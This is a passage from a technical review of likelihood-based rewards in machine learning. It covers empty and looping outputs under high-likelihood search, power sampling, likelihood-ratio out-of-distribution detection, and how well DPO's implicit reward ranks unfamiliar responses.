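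Larger, general-purpose models have empty modes too. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used exact search to find the modes of three versions of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA on 1,000 instructions. The base model's mode was empty for 70.7% of instructions, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, which are both fine-tuned to follow instructions. Non-empty modes could also be degenerate. Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and in 46 cases Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output". When the base model's mode was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with only one answer.

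One of their translation examples shows how an empty output can be the most probable. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty string had a log-likelihood of −7.91, or a probability of about 1 in 2,700. The most probable 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had −9.60, or about 1 in 15,000. The model gives nearly all of its probability to non-empty outputs, but divides it among a great many wordings.

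### Loops that feed themselves

Repetition is the other common result of searching for likely text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 produced half a sentence about a study, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With a width of 64 or more, the search returned no text, as in translation.

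Holtzman and colleagues also measured the probability of a phrase such as "I don't know" as it repeated. The probability rose with each repetition for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases sampled at random. A loop therefore lowers the text's log-likelihood a lot at the start and very little afterwards.

Recent reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, still get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest at different temperatures. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely next tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. A response counted as looping if it contained the same long string at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter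 Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. At higher temperatures, the loops largely disappeared.

Choosing the most probable token at every step does not generally produce the most probable text. These figures therefore describe text that is more probable than an ordinary sample, but the most probable text could look different.

### Total or average likelihood

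Empty replies and loops do well under different versions of the same reward. Suppose a model gives these log-likelihoods to three responses to a question:

| Response | Tokens | Total | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | 1 (the end marker) | −8 | −8 |
| Good answer | 40 | −60 | −1.5 |
| Loop | 400 | −59 | −0.15 |

In the loop, the first 20 tokens have a log-probability of −2 each and the other 380 have −0.05 each. The empty reply has the highest total log-probability and the good answer has the lowest. The loop has the highest average, well above the good answer's, and the empty reply has the lowest. Dividing by length is a common remedy for short outputs, but in this example it replaces the empty reply with the loop as the top-ranked output, and both are degenerate. Another 400 tokens of looping would lower the total to −79 but raise the average to about −0.10, so a reward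 based on the average would favour loops that run to the length limit.

This suggests that a policy trained with total log-likelihood as its reward should drift toward very short responses, and one trained with average log-likelihood should drift toward long, repetitive ones. This assumes that the policy can find these outputs. Repetitive loops may be harder to find because their first repetitions still have low probability.

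Stahlberg and Byrne tested length normalisation with exact search on about half of their sentences. Normalisation raised the BLEU score from 27.2 to 36.4 and produced translations of about the right length, but beam search without normalisation still scored slightly higher, at 37.0. They did not report a switch to loops, but their search only considered translations up to a maximum length, such as 1.2 times the length of the source sentence, so it could not have returned a loop ten times as long as a good translation.

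Some degenerate texts rank above good ones by both total and average log-likelihood. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a translation model that copies its input with a probability of one in a billion. The copy's log-likelihood is −20.7 however long the sentence is. If a good 50-token translation averages −1 per token, its total is −50, while the copy's total is −20.7 and its average is −0.41. Normalising by length doesn't change the ranking because the copy is about as long as the translation.

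### Quality rises with likelihood, then falls

Likelihood is still of some use as a guide to quality. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 texts that spanned a wide range of likelihoods under GPT-2. Each text was 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the result. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58, or about −1.9 per token, and then fell. One reasonable continuation of a sports story had a log-likelihood of −74, while another continuation, at −14, soon began to copy the prompt word for word. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples had a log-likelihood above −58.

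In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested the same idea on mathematical reasoning. *Reasoning with Sampling (2025)* proposes sampling from a "power distribution", formed by raising the model's probability for each complete response to a power greater than one and rescaling the results to sum to one. With a power of 4, this distribution is the optimum of a log-likelihood reward with an entropy weight of 0.25, as described earlier.

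A small example shows why a moderate power can help and a large one can hurt. Suppose a model gives the correct response a probability of 0.20, one tempting wrong response 0.25, and 55 other wrong responses 0.01 each. Ordinary sampling is right 20% of the time. A power of 2 nearly eliminates the 55 scattered errors and raises accuracy to 37%. Higher powers mainly shift probability from the correct response to the tempting wrong one, so accuracy falls to 29% at a power of 4 and 3% at a power of 16.

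Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, prove the general rule. As the power increases, accuracy P changes at a rate of

P(1 − P) × (average log-likelihood of correct responses − average log-likelihood of incorrect ones)

with both averages taken under the power distribution itself. In the example, the difference is 2.0 at a power of 1 and −0.22 at a power of 4. At very large powers, the result depends only on whether the single most probable correct response is more probable than the single most probable incorrect one. If the most probable incorrect response is an empty string, accuracy ends at zero, however good the model's ordinary samples are.

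They then sampled responses to 20 competition problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with powers from 1 to 16. Of the five problems they plotted, one did best at 16 and three did best at an intermediate power. On average, a power of 2 came closest to the best result for each problem. But the sampler is only approximate. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that with a realistic amount of compute, it behaves like a simple climb toward higher likelihood, so the curves reflect the effect of searching harder more than the effect of sampling at an exact power.

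Their own results for Qwen2.5-7B-Base show that moderately favoring high-likelihood outputs can greatly improve accuracy. On 500 mathematics problems, ordinary sampling was right 39.0% of the time and low-temperature sampling 63.1%. Drawing several low-temperature samples and choosing the one with the highest average log-likelihood raised accuracy to 67.2%, while choosing by total log-likelihood gave 62.6%, slightly below low-temperature sampling alone.

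Approximate samplers aimed at a power of 4 also did well. But when Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned the model to match the target distribution closely, its outputs became so short that they could not report an accuracy. They conclude that the approximate samplers avoid this problem because they never reach the target distribution, as happened with beam search in translation. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned version of the model from 73.1% to 78.4%. They suggest that instruction tuning had already taught that version a reasonable response length.

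A wider search does not always help, even at first. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, used perplexity to guide beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions and found no benefit at any width with any of three 7-billion-parameter models. They attribute this to a selection effect. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high by chance, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Any gap between perplexity and correctness would count as noise here, so the result is consistent with target mismatch as well as estimation error.

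### Cartoons that were not in the data

High-likelihood images are also degenerate. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps and normally add a little fresh randomness at each one. Their method follows the usual procedure to a chosen point and then stops adding randomness, which produces images with much higher probability density. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher density than the image their method produced from the same starting point.

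Stopping the added randomness early, while the picture was still mostly noise, tended to produce a blank image. Stopping somewhat later produced cartoon-like drawings, even though the training data contained no cartoons, and stopping near the end produced blurry photographs. The method is guaranteed to find the highest-density image only if the data follow a normal distribution, so images with even higher densities may exist.

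They also blurred photographs from FFHQ-256, a collection of human faces, and found that blurring always raised the likelihood and that stronger blur raised it more. Images with less information, measured by the size of their PNG files, had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97% across 1,344 images (192 at each of seven levels of blur, including none). This is strong evidence about blurring, but the correlation among unblurred photographs could be much weaker.

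Even an accurate density can be highest where there are no data, as with the uniformly grey image in the previous section, so the cartoons do not prove that the model is wrong.

### Is the model wrong?

Stahlberg and Byrne call the empty translations a model error. Yoshida and colleagues reply that even a perfect model's most probable output could be empty if its training data contained a little noise.

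Suppose a sentence has 20 equally common good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the good translations are more probable as long as ε is below 1/3. Now suppose the task is to write an abstract for a scientific paper, with 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts and still 10 bad ones. Each bad abstract is more probable than any good one unless ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model writes a bad abstract only once in a trillion samples, but its most probable outputs are still the bad abstracts.

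This account fits a pattern in their translation model. As source sentences got longer, the empty string became less probable but was more often the model's most probable output. The number of acceptable translations grows exponentially with length, so the probability of each one falls much faster than that of the empty string, which would make target mismatch the cause.

There is also evidence of estimation error. Stahlberg and Byrne tested three systems with different architectures from a single competition entry and found that the most probable output was empty for 47.7%, 41.2% and 25.8% of inputs. If the systems learned from the same data, they cannot all have learned it accurately. The evidence is more direct for loops. Pipis and colleagues compared a teacher model, QwQ-32B, with OpenThinker3-1.5B, a smaller student trained on the teacher's solutions. When both always chose the most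 probable token, the student looped in 30% of responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher.

They reproduced one way this can happen in an artificial task. A small network learned from traces of walks through a graph. At a junction with five exits, the traces took the correct exit with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. The correct exit was hard to identify, and a network that could not tell the exits apart would split the 0.7 evenly, giving each exit 0.14. Going back to the start, at 0.3, would then be the most probable move, and the walk would repeat. When the trained network always took its most probable move, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for choosing an exit at random. The test graphs were of the same kind as the training graphs, so this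 error did not require unfamiliar input.

Once a loop has started, however, a model may be right to give each repetition a higher probability than the last. In another version of the task, one training trace in 1,000 did nothing but loop. In an ordinary trace, a trip from the start to the junction and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so ten in a row have a probability of about 2 in 10 million. A trace that has already looped ten times is almost certainly one of the loop-only traces, so an accurate model should give a high probability to another loop. The trained network's probability of going back rose toward 1 as the loop continued, but it stayed roughly constant when the training data had no loop-only traces.

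In real models, estimation error could start loops and an accurate estimate of noisy data could sustain them. *Repetition In Repetition Out (2023)* supports the second part. Across five datasets, the amount of repetition in the training text correlated strongly with the amount in the generated text, and a training method designed to reduce learning from repetitions made the output substantially less repetitive.

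If a small set of bad outputs is hiding good ones, excluding the bad outputs should reveal the good ones. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, and found that it was nearly always fluent and relevant when the length allowed a complete sentence. This is consistent with the fall in quality among 30-token texts, since 12 tokens leave little room for a loop.

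For the base LLaMA model, researchers guided beam search with a classifier trained to predict whether an output would be good. Human raters preferred the guided output for 55.0% of the prompts and ordinary beam search for 30.5%. The classifier's labels came from a separate reward model, so likelihood alone did not distinguish good outputs from degenerate ones.

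## Does dividing by a reference model cancel the errors?

The failures so far come from using a likelihood alone. DPO's implicit reward divides the trained model's probability by a reference model's, so if both models overrate the same loop or empty reply, the error may cancel. Researchers use similar ratios in out-of-distribution detection to correct for the high likelihoods that models assign to simple images, and their results show when the correction works.

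### Background and content

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat each input as a combination of two parts. The background follows general statistics, like the black area around a handwritten digit or the common function words in a sentence. The content has the patterns that are specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, a model p gives an input x the log-likelihood

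log p(x) = log p + log p(content)

They then train a second model, p₀, on corrupted copies of the training data, typically with 10 to 20% of the pixels or letters replaced at random. This destroys much of the content but keeps the background statistics, so p₀ mainly learns the background. Subtracting its log-likelihood gives

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p − log p₀] + [log p(content) − log p₀(content)]

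The first bracket is zero if both models give the background the same probability. The second bracket measures how much better p predicts the content than p₀ does, and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input.

Suppose p gives a familiar picture log-likelihoods of −100 for the background and −20 for the content, and gives a simple unfamiliar picture −40 and −60. The totals are −120 and −100, so likelihood alone ranks the unfamiliar picture higher. If the reference model p₀ gives each background the same value as p does, but gives the familiar content −35 and the unfamiliar content −60, the log-ratios are 15 and 0, and the familiar picture correctly ranks higher. But if p₀ gives the familiar background −80 instead, the familiar picture's log-ratio falls to −5, and the unfamiliar picture ranks higher again.

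The table gives the AUROC for likelihood alone and for the best version of the ratio.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| DNA of known bacteria | DNA of bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |

For the clothing model, the share of black pixels in a picture had a correlation of 0.85 with the picture's log-likelihood, which supports the background explanation. The DNA model is the closest of the three to a language model, since it predicts a sequence one letter at a time, and its improvement was the smallest. Ren and colleagues also used a separate set of unfamiliar inputs to tune the background model, whereas DPO's reference model is usually the policy's starting point, with no tuning to make errors cancel.

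### A compressor as the reference

The correction that Serrà and colleagues propose for complexity is also a ratio. Their score for an image is

−log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the image's compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A lossless compressor that stores an image in L bits in effect gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, so the compressor acts as a general-purpose reference model. A flat colour takes almost no space, which offsets the high likelihood that the image model gives it.

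For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from below 0.1 to 1.000 on flat colours and 0.950 on house numbers. But with PixelCNN++, it hardly helped to separate CIFAR-10 from the similar photographs in CIFAR-100, raising the AUROC only from 0.526 to 0.535. The result also depended on the compressor used as the reference, and a reasonable general-purpose one can leave detection at chance. When a Glow model trained on clothing had to detect handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

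Lu and colleagues conclude that this correction can improve the separation between datasets while leaving the preference for simple images within a dataset in place. They applied a JPEG-based version of it to Glow and used it to rank the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with PixelCNN++'s ranking from simple to complex, and 0.96 with simplicity as measured by JPEG.

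This could happen because the correction always subtracts one bit for each bit of compressed size. If an extra bit of compressed size raises the model's negative log-likelihood by 1.3 bits, 0.3 bits of the bias remain. But the 0.98 figure is weak evidence by itself. The paper gives no formula for the corrected score, and its JPEG measure is higher for simpler images, so adding it where the method calls for subtracting it would strengthen the bias.

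### The same ratio in language models

In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use a pretrained language model as the reference. They fine-tune a copy of it on familiar data, then divide the pretrained model's probability for a text by the fine-tuned model's. A high ratio marks the text as unfamiliar. The logarithm of this ratio has the same form as DPO's log-ratio with the sign reversed, so text that the detector classifies as familiar would have a high implicit reward.

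These are some of their AUROC results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film-review sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Voice-assistant commands | Commands of other kinds | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| Legitimate Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the result in the first row to length, although it resembles the house-number anomaly. The posts are much longer than the film-review sentences, so their total log-likelihoods are lower. A perfect model would show the same effect, so this result is not evidence of estimation error. The ratio helps because length lowers both models' totals.

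In the last row, the ratio did worse than likelihood alone. Spammers often misspell words deliberately to get past filters, so their messages differ from the ordinary language that the pretrained model represents. The ratio did even worse with the 13-billion-parameter model, at 0.810. This matters for training because a policy can also produce malformed text that neither model predicts well.

In the same study, fine-tuned models answered questions, and the researchers computed the ratio for each answer given its question. This ratio has the same form as the implicit reward. When the unfamiliar data were everyday reasoning questions, the AUROC was 0.988 for a mathematics model and 0.0045 for a legal model. The legal model's score means that fine-tuning had almost always raised the probability of answers to everyday questions more than that of answers to legal questions.

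A likely reason is that the fine-tuned model wrote the answers itself. The average log-ratio of its probability to the pretrained model's, taken over its own answers, is KL(π_fine-tuned‖π_pretrained), which is never negative. This average measures how much fine-tuning changed the answers to a question, even if the fine-tuning data contained nothing like that question. A high log-ratio therefore doesn't always mean that a text resembles the fine-tuning data. This does not show that DPO ranks responses wrongly, because the detector compares answers to different questions, and implicit rewards are comparable only between answers to the same question.

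### Familiarity or quality?

A high log-ratio counts as a sign of familiarity in the detection work and as a sign of quality in DPO. These interpretations agree if the fine-tuning data contain better responses than the reference model usually produces. Suppose the reference model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer 0.1, and fine-tuning on good answers changes these to 0.4 and 0.3. The misconception still has the higher log-likelihood, at −0.92 against −1.20, but the correct answer has the higher log-ratio, at 1.10 against −0.22.

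Dividing by a reference model can therefore correct some target mismatch even when neither model has estimation errors, because a response no longer earns reward just for being common. If the fine-tuning data were poor, the same calculation would reward poor answers.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, also teaches it an implicit reward. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this reward for reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, computing it as the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's likelihood to the pretrained model's. This raised Mistral-7B's average score on four kinds of task from 30.0 to 32.4, whereas more supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 24.2. A KL penalty and a very low learning rate limited how far the policy moved, so the result provides little evidence about how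 the reward behaves on unfamiliar responses.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested whether the reference was necessary. One version of their reward was the log-likelihood under the fine-tuned model. The other subtracted the log-likelihood under a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies' responses with those of the fine-tuned model they had started from. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions:

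| Base model | Without the reference | With the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 60.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.6% | 57.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.5% | 61.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 66.7% |

The reference clearly helped, but Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to log-likelihood's preference for short outputs, so the experiment does not show that estimation errors cancelled. They also found that the halfway copy was about the best reference. They suggest that earlier copies made the rewards too large and variable, while later ones were so similar to the fine-tuned model that little signal remained.

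A log-ratio can also have the opposite length bias, toward longer outputs. When *Self-Rewarding PPO* gave the policy each token's log-ratio as a separate reward, almost every token had a reward of zero or more, and the outputs grew longer and longer. The KL identity explains why this is likely at the start of training, when the policy is the fine-tuned model itself. At any prefix, the average log-ratio over the policy's next token is then a KL divergence, which is never negative, so continuing to write tends to add reward.

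They stopped the growth in response length by giving the whole sum at the end of the response. This changed how training assigned credit to tokens but not which responses scored highest, because the sum for a complete response is the same either way. Li and colleagues also rewarded each token but did not report runaway length. Their reference model was closer to the fine-tuned model, which may have reduced the bonus for each extra token.

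### When do the errors cancel?

Let e be the error in the trained model's log-probability for a response, and e_ref the error in the reference model's. The error in the implicit reward is then

β(e − e_ref)

Dividing by a reference model cancels the errors only if the two models' log-likelihood errors are equal. Suppose the errors are independent and each is typically 20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Their difference is typically √(20² + 20²), or about 28 nats, so with β = 0.1 the reward shifts by about 2.8. A shift of that size can easily reverse the order of two responses whose rewards should differ by 1.0. If both responses have independent errors of this size, the typical error in the gap between their rewards is 4.0.

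An error of 20 nats is not large for a long response, since an average error of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 20 over 400 tokens. If the two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical shift in the reward is 0.1 × 20 × √(2(1 − ρ)). The shift is 0.89 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.28 when ρ is 0.99, and it is below 1.0 only when ρ is above 0.875.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic for DPO. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first their errors are identical and the log-ratio is zero for every response. The optimal policy is the reference model's distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, so if training learns the right factor, the reference model's errors cancel exactly. The comparisons guide the learned factor for responses like those in the preference data. For other responses, the factor is partly a side effect of changing parameters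 that all responses share, so the two models' errors can diverge.

Some indirect evidence suggests that even separately trained models make similar errors. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between how a diffusion model and PixelCNN++ ranked the CIFAR-10 photographs. Two language models with the same starting point should have even more in common. But two models can rank images in the same order with different-sized gaps between them, and errors cancel only if the gaps match.

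Small differences between the two models' log-probabilities can add up over a long response. In the loop from the previous section, the trained model gave each of the last 380 tokens a log-probability of −0.05. If the reference model gives each of them −0.08, the difference is only 0.03 per token, but the total is 11.4 nats, or 1.14 after multiplying by β. That exceeds the margin of 1.0, even though both models assign these tokens high probability.

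A reference model does not make up for missing coverage either. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, C's implicit reward would still be undetermined even if the reference probabilities were perfectly accurate.

### Which rewards have this protection?

Of the five families of reward in the first section, only the log-ratio to a reference model has this protection, and it is partial. A frozen model's likelihood of the output has none. As Zhang, Xiao and colleagues point out for detection, using likelihood alone is equivalent to using a uniform distribution as the reference. A uniform distribution doesn't share a language model's biases, so it can't cancel them. Self-certainty also has a uniform reference, so it has no protection either.

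When a teacher's log-probabilities are used alone as the reward, nothing cancels their errors either. On-policy distillation usually subtracts the student's log-probabilities, which amounts to using a ratio of the two models' probabilities, but the student still learns to copy the teacher's errors.

When the reward is the likelihood of a known answer, there is no reference model to divide by, but some errors still cancel. Every rollout for a prompt is scored on the same answer, so comparing two rollouts during training cancels any error that depends only on the answer's wording, but not errors that depend on the reasoning before it.

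## How well do implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses?

Researchers can test an implicit reward on existing responses before a policy exploits it. They usually measure ranking accuracy, which is the share of response pairs in which the response an annotator preferred has the higher reward. The two responses in each pair answer the same prompt, and neither was used in training. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 50%.

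### Other people's preferences

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same three language models (two sizes of Google's Gemma and one Mistral model). They trained each reward model on one of three collections of preferences, then had it rank held-out pairs of responses from that collection and pairs from five others. The collections have different prompts, response sources and judges. In UltraFeedback, for example, GPT-4 chose between answers from several language models, while in HH-RLHF people chose between replies in conversations with Claude.

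These are the average accuracies over the nine combinations of language model and training collection:

| Reward model | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |

Implicit and explicit rewards are equally accurate on familiar collections, but the explicit reward is about 3 points more accurate on unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues also report that the implicit reward's drop in accuracy across five shifted settings averages 3% and reaches 7% at most. Three of those settings are in the table. In the fourth, the prompts stay the same but Llama 3 models write the responses. In the fifth, a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts ranks summaries of news articles.

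The implicit reward falls 13 points on other collections and the explicit reward falls 10, so most of the fall in the table is common to both. Some of this shared fall may come from harder pairs or from judges with different standards. The rest looks like the result of missing coverage, which affects explicit rewards too. Only the 3-point difference between them could come from using likelihoods.

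The implicit reward sometimes does better. When a Gemma-2B model was trained on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between chatbots, its implicit reward averaged 60.1% accuracy on RewardBench, a set of difficult comparisons, against 56.3% for the explicit reward. With the other two training collections, the explicit reward led by 5.7 and 6.9 points.

A small loss of accuracy can matter when developers use the reward to label new training data. Lin and colleagues had a Gemma-2B policy write eight responses to each prompt, then trained it on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. After two rounds, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards but only to 11.1% with implicit ones, about a quarter of the gain.

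*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) takes the opposite view, that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift while DPO's implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout optimisation. The implicit reward does stay aligned, because the policy defines it. But this makes every policy optimal for its own implicit reward (with the usual KL penalty), however bad its responses are, so the alignment is not evidence that the reward is right.

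The gap is wider on *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that covers diverse preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of the same size, reached 68.0%. The two models differ in more than the form of the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that form.

### New wording and new subjects

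The collections that Lin and colleagues used differ in both wording and subject matter, so Razin and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 UltraFeedback comparisons. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the held-out responses to change only the wording, and used mathematics and code to change the subject.

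| Responses to rank | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit reward ranked paraphrases more accurately than the implicit reward in every run. On the new subjects, the implicit reward was as accurate as the explicit one in one case and much more accurate in the other two. The researchers do not settle why. Implicit rewards therefore do not consistently get worse, relative to explicit ones, as responses become less familiar.

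In the table, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward model by about 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit reward model's accuracy more. Implicit rewards were already 11 points behind on ordinary held-out responses, so the table does not show that they are more sensitive to a change of wording. But Razin and colleagues regard even the ordinary test as a mild change of wording, because its responses resemble the training examples in structure but use different words. Both kinds of model had ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so the gap appeared on new text. Lin and colleagues found almost no gap on held-out responses, perhaps because they trained on far more comparisons and so left fewer wordings unseen.

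The gap between explicit and implicit rewards was much larger when the reward models were trained on 1,000 mathematics comparisons. Both kinds correctly ranked about 97% of held-out pairs from the same source. On the RewardBench mathematics pairs, however, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Implicit rewards trained on general chat had done better on those pairs, scoring 73.7%.

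In a small controlled experiment, implicit rewards reversed their ranking when the responses were reworded. The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over responses that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". Both learned this perfectly and applied it to new statements. When the researchers replaced the responses with paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

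### How a paraphrase can lose reward

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the last layer of the network. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden representation. The last layer then scores each token in the vocabulary by combining this representation with a separate set of weights for that token. An explicit reward model instead applies a single set of weights to the representation of the whole response.

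They worked out how one training step on a pair of responses changes the reward of some other response, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward, the change is proportional to

h(other) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)]

where h is a hidden representation and the dot is an inner product, which is larger when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. If the representations capture meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response gains reward whatever words it uses.

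An implicit reward depends on a response's wording. Suppose that each response is a single token, and that a model gives "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope" probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. An annotator prefers "yes" to "no", and the training step changes only the weights for those two tokens. If it multiplies the odds of "yes" against "sure" by e (about 2.72) and divides the odds of "no" against "sure" by the same amount, the four probabilities become 0.73, 0.13, 0.07 and 0.07. "Sure" and "nope" each lose a third of their probability, although "sure" means the same as the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, both have an implicit reward of −0.04, so the reward does not rank "sure" above "nope".

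Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses with fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% no matter how long training lasts. An explicit reward can rank the same pairs correctly if the representations are well organised.

With longer responses, implicit rewards can rank paraphrases in the wrong order. Suppose the preferred response has "yes" after one phrase and the rejected response has "no" after another. Training raises the probability of "yes" after the first phrase, which lowers that of "certainly", and reduces the probability of "no" after the second, which raises that of "nope". A paraphrase of the preferred response can therefore lose reward while a paraphrase of the rejected one gains it, which would explain an accuracy of 2%. The experiments trained all of the network's parameters, so the pattern does not depend on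 fixed representations.

This failure differs from the one in image models because it can occur even if the starting model doesn't overrate simple or repetitive text. The comparisons don't cover "sure" or "nope", so the form of the reward determines how training scores them.

The researchers also trained models to say whether a response was correct, and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. This reward ranked 66.7% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, close to the explicit reward's 68.7%. The implicit reward's weakness therefore seems to come from adding up the probabilities of the response's own tokens, not from using token probabilities in general.

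The reference model does not explain the pattern either, because implicit rewards without one showed it too. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that dropping the reference model did not reduce accuracy when implicit rewards scored solutions to mathematics problems. Dividing by a reference model's likelihoods helped greatly in the detection work described earlier, but those models had not been trained on comparisons between good and bad examples. Training on comparisons may already correct much of what the reference model would.

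### Does judging require generating?

A rival explanation for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards is that producing an answer is often harder than checking one. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, while the model behind an implicit reward is also a policy, so it may have to learn to produce them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, training a policy directly on preferences gives the same result as fitting a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, provided that both can represent the same rewards. But in practice, using an explicit reward model did better by 10 to 12 percentage points on summaries of Reddit posts, even though both methods used the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser. The explicit reward model also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than the policy's log-likelihood,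 which in turn did better than DPO's log-ratio.

They suggest this is because a good summary is simpler to recognise than to write. Networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good reward model but not a good policy. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summaries about as well as one of the same size. They also predicted that using an explicit reward model would lose its advantage if judging were as hard as writing. The advantage shrank to about 1 point with two-word summaries, and vanished when they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A model can predict that score accurately only if it can reproduce the human summary, so judging is as hard as writing.

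Razin and colleagues reply that a model can rank responses without being able to generate them. An implicit reward depends on how much training has raised a response's probability, not on how high the probability is. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, even if training multiplies the total probability of correct responses by at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion samples, the trained model could rank perfectly and still produce one only about once in 45 million samples.

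One experiment compared implicit and explicit rewards on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be hard in general, but checking one is easy. Researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes through networks of ten points. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, and the explicit reward 98.0%. Yet the model behind the implicit reward generated no valid route for any network in the training or test sets.

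*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found a similar split in mathematics. Its implicit reward models helped to pick the best of several solutions, but only one of them also improved at writing solutions, and that model was the worst at picking them.

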